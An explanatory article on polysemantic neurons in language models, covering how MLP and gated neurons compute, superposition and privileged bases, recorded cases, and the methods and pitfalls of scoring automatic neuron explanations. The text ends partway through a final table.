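# Neurons that respond to unrelated concepts in language models, and what they show about shared activation space

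## What a neuron and an activation space are

A polysemantic neuron is a single unit of a neural network that responds to two or more seemingly unrelated concepts. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, one neuron might take high values both in legal contracts and in sentences that express regret. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the internal parts of a network compute, often explain these neurons by saying that the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so the concepts share its activation space, the space of its internal numbers.

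That explanation makes several claims, and each could be false while the others are true. It claims that the neuron fires for both concepts, that the concepts are as unrelated as they look, that the model uses the neuron's output in both cases, and that the concepts share a neuron because the model lacks room. The phrase "according to need" adds that the sharing adapts to what the model must represent. The matter became contested again in November 2026, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, that neurons are easier to interpret than most of the field had assumed. Understanding the dispute requires knowing what a neuron computes and which space it belongs to.

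### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a learned table, passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, and then converts each resulting vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each block has two layers. The attention layer moves information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately and contains the neurons.

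Neither layer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so that at any one token, in a formula that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in full,

vector after the block = vector before the block + attention update + MLP update.

The running total is called the residual stream, a notion that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all layers communicate. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it takes weighted sums of the stream's numbers, and "writes" to it when it adds a vector to it. What a layer has written stays in the total until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

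### What one neuron computes

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. Call the residual vector that enters the layer x (in practice a rescaled copy of it). In the classic design the neuron computes a single number, its activation:

a = f(w_in · x + b)

Here w_in is a vector of input weights, b is a constant called the bias, and the dot product w_in · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. The sum is large when x points roughly the same way as w_in. The function f is the activation function. The simplest, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive numbers alone; GELU, which many models use, is a smooth version of it. The neuron then adds to the residual stream the vector

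a · w_out

where w_out is its output weight vector. The layer's whole update is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons, plus in some models a constant.

Suppose a residual stream has only two dimensions, and a ReLU neuron has w_in = (1, 1), b = −1 and w_out = (0, 2). At a token where x = (3, −1), the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the activation is 1 and the neuron adds (0, 2) to the stream. At a token where x = (−3, 1), the sum is −3 + 1 − 1 = −3, so the activation is 0 and the neuron adds nothing. Researchers usually say that the neuron "fires" at the first token but not at the second.

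Training fixes w_in, b and w_out, and only x and a change from token to token, so a neuron can only add a longer or shorter copy of the same vector, w_out, to the stream. If it fires equally strongly on a contract and on an apology, it adds the same vector both times. Any later difference between the two cases must come from the rest of the stream.

### Gated neurons and their two poles

Many recent models use a different design, SwiGLU, which Shazeer (2020) proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that have adopted it. A SwiGLU neuron reads the residual stream twice, with a gate vector g and a second input vector u, and multiplies the results:

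a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU, also called Swish, is the function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). For large positive z, it is almost equal to z. As z becomes more negative, it falls from zero to a minimum of about −0.28, then rises back towards zero. As before, the neuron adds a · w_out to the stream.

The second factor, u · x, can have either sign, and so the activation can too. Let g = (1, 1) and u = (1, −1), and consider four tokens:

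| x | g · x | u · x | SiLU(g · x) | activation a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 2 | 4 | 1.76 | 7.05 |
| (−1, 3) | 2 | −4 | 1.76 | −7.05 |
| (−3, 1) | −2 | −4 | −0.24 | 0.95 |
| (1, −3) | −2 | 4 | −0.24 | −0.95 |

At the first token the neuron adds about seven copies of w_out to the stream, and at the second it subtracts about seven. Each sign of the activation is a pole of the neuron, and each pole can have its own meaning. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron whose largest positive activations occur on computer code with comparison and minus signs and on formal text about positive and negative quantities. Its strongest negative activations occur on expressions of time, for example in a sentence saying that something did not happen until 1817.

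The last two rows of the table show that a negative gate also produces activations, though weaker ones. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, therefore sorts a neuron's activations by the signs of both factors. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the final layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches the word "again". Its positive activations could come from two positive factors or from two negative ones. The strongest activations from two positive factors showed no obvious pattern. The strongest from two negative factors, a combination found in 17.34% of all cases, often occurred where "again" was the correct or a plausible next word. Looking only at the neuron's largest positive activations would have missed these cases.

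The choice of which pole to call positive is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of u and w_out together changes the sign of every activation but not the neuron's effect on the stream, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. The paper also compares what neurons in 12 models read from the stream with what they write to it. In the early and middle layers, neurons tend to add more of a direction they detect, while in later layers they tend more to remove it.

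### Two activation spaces

The activations of all the neurons in one MLP layer at one token form a vector with one entry per neuron. This vector lies in the layer's neuron space, where each neuron is an axis. The residual stream at the same token is also a vector, but in a different space. Researchers call both spaces "activation space".

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper. A gated layer has three weight matrices where the classic layer has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the number of weights equal, which would lower the ratio from four to about 2.7. All layers share the same residual stream, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model with classic layers, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1.

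### Concepts and feature directions

A concept here is a property of the text that a person can name, such as being a legal contract, being in French, or expressing the speaker's regret. A feature direction is a direction in an activation space along which the model represents one such property. In the standard example, which uses word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction for gender. Adding that direction to the vector for "king" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

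Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the idea in a formula. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths s₁, s₂, ..., and W₁, W₂, ... are their directions, then the activation vector is

s₁W₁ + s₂W₂ + ...

They call a representation of this form linear and caution that this is not a trivial assumption. They also found "feature" hard to define and considered three working definitions without firmly committing to any. The support for the linear view is partly practical. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, cite work that uses a direction in the residual stream to recover whether a factual statement is true, and other work that steers a model's behaviour by adding such a vector to the stream. Researchers look for feature directions with several tools, including sparse autoencoders,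 which are separate networks that learn to split activations into many candidate directions.

A feature direction in the neuron space may lie along a single axis, so that one neuron represents the concept, or at an angle to the axes, so that many neurons represent it together. In the residual stream, only the concept's direction and how much it overlaps with other directions matter.

Concepts can overlap in the residual stream but not in the neuron space, or the reverse. Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream represents three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart, and three ReLU neurons each have their input weights along one of them. When only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the activations after ReLU are 1, 0 and 0. By symmetry, each neuron responds to only one concept, even though the stream has fewer dimensions than there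 are concepts. If two concepts instead have a residual axis each, they do not overlap in the stream, but a neuron with input weights (1, 1) responds to either one. A finding about a neuron therefore describes the neuron space of its layer, not necessarily the residual stream. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the mathematical limits on how many features fit into a given width likewise hold for one specified representation at a time.

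### Why the axes of the neuron space are special

A rotated set of axes, each a mixture of many neurons, can describe a layer's activations without losing information. The neuron axes are still special because the model applies its nonlinear activation function to each neuron separately.

The activation function acts on each neuron's value separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two ReLU neurons have the values 3 and −1. ReLU turns these into 3 and 0. If the pair (3, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly (2.83, 1.41), and ReLU leaves it unchanged because both numbers are positive. Rotating back then gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0), so the rotated layer computes something different. Gated neurons also depend on the axes, because both SiLU and the multiplication are applied to each neuron separately.

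The residual stream has no such step. Layers read from it and write to it through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically but uses different coordinates. The rescaling before each layer complicates this only slightly. Researchers therefore say that neuron activations have a privileged basis and that the residual stream, in theory, has none. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) say they study MLP activations because the privileged basis makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) adds that activations may cluster along the privileged axes during training.

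In practice, the residual axes are not wholly arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) set out to explain why a few residual coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if features point in random directions. They trained models with random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads or writes. These models performed essentially as well as ordinary ones, so transformers do not need special residual axes. They provisionally concluded that the most likely source of these axes is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately.

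De Varda and colleagues measured the size of the effect in 12 language models, three of which are not transformers. They matched each residual coordinate in one model to the coordinate in another that correlated best with it across 627 sentences. After a random rotation, the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models they compared, and the best rotation they could find matched the models far better than the original axes did. Residual axes are therefore only weakly special, mostly as a result of training, whereas neuron axes are special because of the layer's design.

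A privileged axis need not have a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues (2022) treat a privileged basis as only a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for privileged axes. De Varda and colleagues also use the word for coordinates of the residual stream.

### Polysemantic and monosemantic neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to two or more seemingly unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Both terms describe what an observer finds when comparing a neuron's activations with the text, not what causes the pattern. Polysemanticity is easy to confuse with superposition, which is the representation of more feature directions than a space has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed superposition as one explanation of polysemantic neurons, but it can also occur in a space with no privileged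 axes, where it does not make sense to ask what a single neuron means.

The word "seemingly" belongs in the definition because whether concepts are related depends on how the observer divides them up. Tigges and colleagues stress that responses which look unrelated may share a regularity that we can see only after understanding the computation they support. A neuron that fires on contracts and on apologies responds to two concepts if we classify them as law and emotion, but perhaps to one if we group them as cases where someone owes something to someone else. The number of concepts can also be unclear for gated neurons. A neuron with one clear meaning when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative is polysemantic as a whole, even though the sign distinguishes the two meanings.

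## The recorded cases and the argument built on them

### Image models

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in an image classifier, InceptionV1, rather than a language model. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Their evidence came from feature visualization, which generates an image by repeatedly adjusting the input to raise one neuron's activation. For this neuron, the technique produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron was not detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share, since a detector for a shared shape should have produced that shape.

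In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), including Olah, were slightly more cautious about what appears to be the same neuron. They could not totally rule out that a cat's paw and the front of a car have something deep in common, but they thought it simpler to suppose that the network had grouped unrelated features together.

Olah and colleagues did not think such neurons were typical. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they believed that most neurons, or in some cases other directions in the neuron space, were understandable. But polysemantic neurons made it much harder to trace how a network computes something. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the connection could stand for any of 25 pairs. When they described the cat-and-car neuron, they also conjectured that such neurons form because a network represents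 each feature with several neurons at once, "presumably" so that a limited number of neurons can hold more features.

Another often-cited set of examples comes from ResNet50, also an image classifier. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes what Dreyer and colleagues found in the model's second-to-last layer in 2024. Neuron 1929 fired strongly on images of lipstick and of wild boars. Neuron 696 responded to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers, and neuron 1506 to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with numbers, so those two may be a single visual pattern, but it is harder to see what lipstick and wild boars have in common.

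Solinsky and Pakhomov attribute these neurons to the axes a network uses, rather than to a lack of room, because a network can represent the same concepts along different sets of axes. In their example, a three-dimensional space represents "noun", "singular" and "animal" along one axis each. A change of coordinates mixes all three concepts into every axis, although the space still has as many dimensions as concepts. They concede that nonlinear activation functions, which make the neuron axes special, push concepts towards single neurons to some extent.

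### Language models

Elhage and colleagues, in *Softmax Linear Units*, called polysemanticity "especially severe" in transformer language models, but published descriptions of individual neurons in these models are less striking than the cat-and-car neuron. One frequently repeated example comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a one-block transformer whose MLP layer has 512 ReLU neurons. One of these neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues cite it in their introduction to show why they looked for better units of analysis than neurons.

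Because the model has only one block, no later layer can transform the neuron's output. Elhage and colleagues note that, apart from the rescaling of the stream, the neuron's activation therefore has a linear effect on the score of every possible next token. The neuron raises the scores of one fixed set of tokens and lowers those of another, whether the text is Korean or an HTTP request.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* provides more systematic evidence from larger models. It tested for over 100 features in seven language models by training simple classifiers that could use only a few neurons at a time. Some neurons seemed to have one meaning, such as one that fired on French text. Another fired on six unrelated n-grams (short sequences of tokens), and many neurons in the early layers each fired for a large collection of unrelated n-grams and other local patterns. A small combination of such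 neurons was still enough to recognise a particular n-gram.

A shortage of neurons is a natural explanation here. Elhage and colleagues observed that neurons in early layers often join tokens into words, for example by firing on "ing" when it completes "Trending". A language has far more such words and fixed phrases than an MLP layer has neurons. Most of these words and phrases are absent from any given sentence, so two that share a neuron will rarely occur at the same token.

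More recent methods describe a neuron with several labels instead of one. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) proposes a framework for doing this. *NeuronScope* (2026) explains that a single description has to be a vague generalisation, which misses the specific patterns on which the neuron fires.

Other studies count neurons without naming what they respond to. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) treats a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active neurons for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the most active neurons for positive and negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the roughly 30% expected by chance. But because both classes are film reviews, a neuron that fires only on the names of actors could be highly active in both and would count as polysemantic, even though it responds to only one concept.

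Elhage and colleagues instead asked how often a neuron appears to have a single meaning. Evaluators spent one or two minutes per neuron reading text snippets in which it fired heavily, then judged whether one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. About 35% of neurons in ordinary transformers passed, though the rate varied by evaluator, from about 20% for one to about 40% for the other two. The result does not prove that a neuron is monosemantic or polysemantic. When a neuron fails, for example, the evaluator may have missed a single unfamiliar concept. The team later became more pessimistic about the measure because a neuron's strongest firings reveal little about its weaker ones.

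### Few cases involve abstract concepts

Most of these neurons respond to things that can be recognised from surface features. The image neurons respond to visible objects. Citations, HTTP requests and Korean text differ in their characters and punctuation, and an n-gram is a sequence of tokens. None of the cases resembles a neuron that fires for both legal contracts and regret, which would require the model to recognise a passage's subject or attitude.

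Some evidence points the other way. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found that neurons in the middle layers more often seemed dedicated to a single higher-level property of the context. Elhage and colleagues likewise found a middle-layer neuron that appears to fire on numbers only when they count people. However, they had modified the model's activation function to make its neurons easier to interpret, so this neuron may not be typical of ordinary models.

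The way researchers search could also explain why few abstract polysemantic neurons have been recorded. A person skimming snippets will notice Korean text but may not notice that several passages all express regret. Elhage and colleagues found that their modification helped much less in their largest model, which had 64 layers, and suggested that its neurons might represent more sophisticated concepts that one or two minutes of reading would not reveal. Abstract polysemantic neurons may therefore be more common than the published examples suggest, though those examples do not establish this.

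### The source of the "adaptive sharing" claim

Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*. Reviewing earlier work, they write that at a more abstract level certain units "encode semantically distant concepts simultaneously, revealing an adaptive sharing of activation space". Their source is *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study in which GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron in GPT-2 and scored how well the description matched the neuron's activations.

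OpenAI's summary of the study, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, does not support the sentence. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. The summary mentions polysemanticity only among the limitations, where it suggests that neurons "could be highly polysemantic" or could represent single concepts that people do not understand or have no words for. Either could produce a low score, but so could a poor description of a simple neuron, since GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those that humans wrote.

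The summary gives no example of a neuron that encodes distant concepts and does not discuss adaptive sharing. OpenAI also cautions that the method explains a neuron's behaviour only in terms of the input text and does not cover the neuron's effects on the rest of the model. A score for one description cannot show how a model divides its neurons among concepts, or whether that division responds to need. The word "simultaneously" also goes beyond the evidence, because a neuron can respond to a contract in one document and an apology in another without responding to both at the same time.

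The sentence before it has a similar problem. Pichat and colleagues write that some neurons respond to mixed categories of tokens and cite *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024), which works with images. That paper selects similar images from those that activate a neuron, so that a model can name one concept they share. It mentions polysemantic neurons as a known obstacle and cites earlier work for them.

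The claim may still be true, but it needs evidence other than these citations. Pichat and colleagues do not base their own theory on the claim. They present superposition as the current explanation of polysemantic neurons, then propose an alternative in which a neuron combines categories from neurons in the preceding layer.

### Dogs and democracy

In the same review, Pichat and colleagues write that a single neuron may respond both to images of dogs and to the concept of democracy, and they cite *Softmax Linear Units*. That paper's discussion of polysemantic neurons does not mention such a neuron and uses the familiar example of cat heads, car fronts and paws. For the paper, Elhage and colleagues studied language models that take only text as input, so none of the neurons they examined could have responded to a picture of a dog.

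The wording "may be activated" also suggests that the example is hypothetical. Unless another source reports such a neuron, the example is best read as an illustration of what polysemanticity could look like. If the neuron had been observed, it would be the clearest case of one that responds to both a concrete concept and an unrelated abstract one.

### The argument in five premises

The explanation from scarcity remains standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November 2026, attributes neurons' responses to apparently unrelated concepts to "representational constraints and superposition". This joins an observation to its explanation in one step. For a neuron that seems to respond to legal contracts and to regret, the full argument has five premises. Each needs a different kind of evidence, so we can test them in turn:

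1. **The neuron fires for both concepts.** A few striking snippets are not enough. The neuron must respond to contracts and to regret in general, and not to some phrase that happened to occur in the snippets.

2. **The concepts are distant.** If the neuron detects something that contracts and apologies have in common, such as an obligation, there is no sharing to explain.

3. **The model uses both firings.** The cases above mostly concern what makes a neuron fire, not what its firing does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets a higher standard for saying that a neuron corresponds to the concept "blue": it must fire on the word, stay near zero elsewhere, and shift the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts when researchers manipulate it. A shared neuron would have to affect the output in this way for both of its concepts.

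4. **The concepts share a neuron because neurons are scarce.** Even if the model uses both firings, it may have had room to keep them apart. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers often treated superposition as the default explanation because it seemed intuitively compelling, although there was little evidence for it. They regarded their own results as moderate evidence in its favour, while Bricken and colleagues called it "one potential cause".

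5. **The allocation adapts to need.** Concepts could share neurons for want of room and still end up together by accident. One meaning of "adaptive" is that training gives important concepts their own neurons and makes the others share, as Elhage and colleagues thought possible. Another is that a trained model reassigns its neurons from one text to the next. Since training fixes each neuron's weights, the second kind of adaptation would require the rest of the model to change what the neuron responds to or how later layers use its output.

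## Finding the contexts in which a neuron fires

### What it means to respond to a concept

The first premise is that the neuron fires for both concepts, for example for legal contracts and for regret. Testing it requires a definition of "fires for a concept" that a neuron can fail to meet. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat a concept as a set of strings. The concept "years between 2000 and 2003", for instance, is the set that contains "2000", "2001", "the year before 2002" and so on. A neuron represents the concept if it fires on all of these strings and on no others. If E is the set and a(q) is the neuron's activation on a string q, then

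a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in E.

A neuron can fall short in two ways: it may not fire on "2001", or it may fire on "pizza". Huang and colleagues measure these failures with two proportions:

- **Precision** is the share of the strings in E on which the neuron fires.
- **Recall** is the share of the strings on which the neuron fires that belong to E.

A neuron with two unrelated meanings cannot satisfy the definition for either. Suppose a neuron fires on every contract, on every expression of regret and on nothing else, and that the two are equally common. "Legal contracts" then has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.5, because it covers half of the text on which the neuron fires. The same is true of "expressions of regret". Evidence for the first premise must therefore show high precision for each concept and also that the neuron rarely fires on other text, because a neuron that fires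 on everything has perfect precision for every concept.

A threshold of zero suits ReLU neurons, whose activations are often exactly zero. Gated neurons almost never have an activation of exactly zero, so researchers must either choose a higher threshold or use a measure that doesn't need one. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of a concept across a whole dataset. An exact calculation requires labelling every input for that concept. With three raters, this would cost about $600 to test one explanation of one neuron, so the paper estimates the correlation from a sample. Most studies use a cheaper method and start from the texts that activate the neuron most strongly.

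### Reading the strongest firings

Researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the excerpts with the highest values. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Their corpus combined chatbot conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text, in sequences of at most 95 tokens.

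Because Llama's neurons are gated, Choi and colleagues kept separate lists for the most positive and the most negative activations. One neuron's positive list includes passages about the eastern Sierra and beers from the East Coast, while its negative list has Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. The two lists look like opposite ends of one concept, though someone who mixed them might see only assorted American geography.

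The way researchers rank excerpts also affects what they find. Choi and colleagues ranked each excerpt by its single highest activation, while *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* uses the average activation over an excerpt of 512 tokens. By that measure, an excerpt where the neuron reaches 10 on one word and stays at zero elsewhere averages about 0.02, so it ranks below one where the neuron stays at 0.1 throughout. Ranking by average therefore favours concepts that run through a whole passage, such as legal language, over those that appear in a single word.

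Even a good list of excerpts can mislead readers. One neuron in Llama's last layer fired on a notice to shareholders, a Russian text about datasets, a software bug report and an Italian passage about black holes. These excerpts share no topic. Choi and colleagues had a language model propose five descriptions of the neuron and tested how well each predicted its activations. Four scored between 0.01 and 0.28, but the fifth, which described word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. Such fragments also occur in "ABLE", "NOTABUG" and "stabilito".

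### Explaining, simulating and scoring

This way of testing a description comes from OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, in which GPT-4 both wrote and tested the explanations. It has three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation at each token rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and writes a short explanation.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives the explanation and other excerpts without their activations, and predicts the activation at each token.
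3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, reports that only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7%) had explanations that captured more than half the variance in their activations. That threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, because the share of variance a linear prediction explains is the square of the correlation.

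Choi and colleagues later improved the explanations by training a smaller model to do the simulation, generating 25 candidate explanations for each neuron and keeping the best one. Their method cost about five cents per neuron. On neurons that people had also described, the automatic explanations scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The low scores in 2023 were therefore partly due to the methods of the time, and they do not measure how mixed the neurons were.

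A high score does not prove that an explanation is correct. OpenAI scored each explanation on ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the error can affect the score only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If 0.1% of excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the explanation can receive a perfect score.

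Huang and colleagues then tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 compare that text with the explanation. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

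A recall of 0.50 means that the explanations missed about half of the firings in the test. Some of these may be responses to a second concept. However, the test counted any activation above zero as a firing, so it included very weak ones that may not affect the model's output. The test shows that the explanations were incomplete, but not how many concepts each neuron had.

### One explanation for a neuron with two meanings

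Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on contracts and on expressions of regret, and 0 on everything else. The ten scoring excerpts are three contracts, two apologies and five random texts on other subjects. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each excerpt have one activation and let each explanation predict either 10 or 0. Three explanations then receive these scores:

| Explanation | Excerpts on which it predicts firing | Correlation |
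|---|---|---|
| Legal contracts | 3 contracts | 0.65 |
| Formal or emotional language | 3 contracts, 2 apologies, 2 random texts | 0.65 |
| Legal contracts or expressions of regret | 3 contracts, 2 apologies | 1.00 |

The first explanation is accurate about one meaning but omits the other. The second covers both by being vague, and it would also score 1.00 if none of the random texts were formal or emotional. A reader can't tell from a score of 0.65 which of these problems an explanation has.

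EleutherAI, an open research group, describes the same two errors for a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. EleutherAI adds that scoring by simulation is biased towards recall, which favours broad explanations. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* says that explanations of the directions found by sparse autoencoders are also overly broad and neglect polysemanticity. It proposes testing an explanation on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, because random text seldom exposes a vague explanation.

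The test can also miss the second meaning entirely. If the neuron fires slightly more strongly on contracts than on regret, the five strongest excerpts may all be contracts. If 1% of texts express regret, there is only about a 5% chance that any of the five random excerpts will. The other 95% of the time, "legal contracts" scores 1.00 and the neuron appears monosemantic.

### Looking for several meanings

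Several newer methods sort a neuron's behaviour into groups and describe each group separately. Some sort the neuron's input values, some sort the texts on which it fires, and others sort a language model's descriptions of those texts.

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) uses the entry-by-entry products in the dot product w_in · x, before they are summed, as a record of why the neuron fired. Suppose w_in = (2, 2). The inputs (3, 0) and (0, 3) both give a sum of 6, but the products are (6, 0) and (0, 6). The lists of products show that the neuron fires equally strongly for two different reasons.

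Foote applied this to every neuron in GPT-2 small, using 10,000 web texts. For each neuron he kept up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of its highest known activation, then merged examples whose lists of products were similar. One neuron in the seventh layer had six groups, two of which concerned numbers of events. Foote reports that such related but distinct behaviours are quite common. In another neuron, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered those of a rare one by almost 50 to 1. Someone reading 20 random examples would miss the rare behaviour about two times in three. Even among 100 examples, the most he kept for any neuron, only about two would show the rare behaviour, which is thin evidence of a second meaning.

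The method also depends on the axes of the residual stream, which are only weakly special. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In the example above, the input weights become (2.83, 0) and the two inputs become (2.12, −2.12) and (2.12, 2.12). The list of products is then (6, 0) in both cases, so the two reasons for firing look identical. The number of groups therefore depends on the axes as well as the neuron. GPT-2's actual axes do seem to be useful for grouping, since Foote's groups were tighter and further apart than those he obtained from the unmultiplied vectors.

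*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* instead groups the texts by meaning. It takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, converts each into a vector that represents its meaning, and divides the vectors into five clusters. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts, in which the tokens with the highest activations are marked. Because the clustering uses the meaning of the whole excerpt, a neuron that fires on one common word could produce separate clusters for cooking and football. The marked tokens may help Gemini identify the shared word, but its description may still leave the word out.

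PRISM tests a description by having a language model write ten new texts that fit the description, then comparing the neuron's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score, AUROC, is the probability that one of the new texts activates the neuron more than one of the random texts does, so a description that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
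|---|---|---|
| Best of PRISM's five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Average of PRISM's five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Single explanation from an earlier method | 0.64 (OpenAI) | 0.59 (Choi and colleagues) |

The best description scores much higher than the single explanation, but it was chosen from five. With only ten texts per description, the best of five useless descriptions would score about 0.61 on average by chance. The scores of 0.85 and 0.71 are above that, so PRISM usually finds at least one description that fits. A shared neuron needs at least two descriptions that fit. The other four descriptions average 0.60 in GPT-2 XL, so some of its neurons could have second meanings, but they average 0.47 in Llama, which is no better than chance.

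Readers may also disagree about what a cluster contains. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* compares Gemini's labels with those of a person who saw the same excerpts. Both sets of labels described a mix of concepts, including special occasions and US presidents. But the person's labels also included "separation" and "encryption", where Gemini's included recollection and personal experiences.

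*NeuronScope* sorts written descriptions of what activates a neuron. GPT-4o first writes a deliberately inclusive explanation of the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. The method then splits this explanation into single conditions, each of the form "this neuron activates when ...", clusters those with similar wording, and keeps one from each cluster. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites each remaining condition up to five times, guided by how well it predicts the neuron's activations.

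The study covers 200 neurons in each of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The rewriting raised the correlation in every layer by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama but only 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two models. These averages may not hold for neurons in general, because the study included only the ones that fired most often.

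The published examples also suggest that some of the "meanings" listed for a neuron are not separate concepts. One Llama neuron has six, all related to programming: isolated symbols in code, plus signs that mark added lines, the "#" that starts a comment in Python, faulty code, unfinished code, and the start of a comment line. GPT-4o's first draft also mentioned words such as "calculate" and "compute", perhaps the best candidate for a separate concept, but the final list leaves them out. Another neuron supposedly has three meanings, the third of which includes the first two: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a notable institution, and towns of any kind.

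The number of meanings counted for a neuron thus depends on how finely a method divides them. The Alignment Forum essay cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues that found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron in a small language model. PRISM always produces five clusters, then uses a similarity score to check whether their descriptions differ. These patterns and clusters are candidates for a second concept, and researchers still need to test each one on new text.

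### Concepts that activate a neuron at different strengths

All of these methods begin with strong firings, which is a problem if the neuron fires more strongly for one concept than for the other. Suppose that concepts A and B are equally common, and that the neuron's activations follow a normal distribution for each, with a mean of 8 for A, a mean of 5 for B, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A researcher who looks only at activations above a certain threshold would see the following:

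| Threshold | Share of A's firings above it | Share of B's firings above it | B's share of all firings above it |
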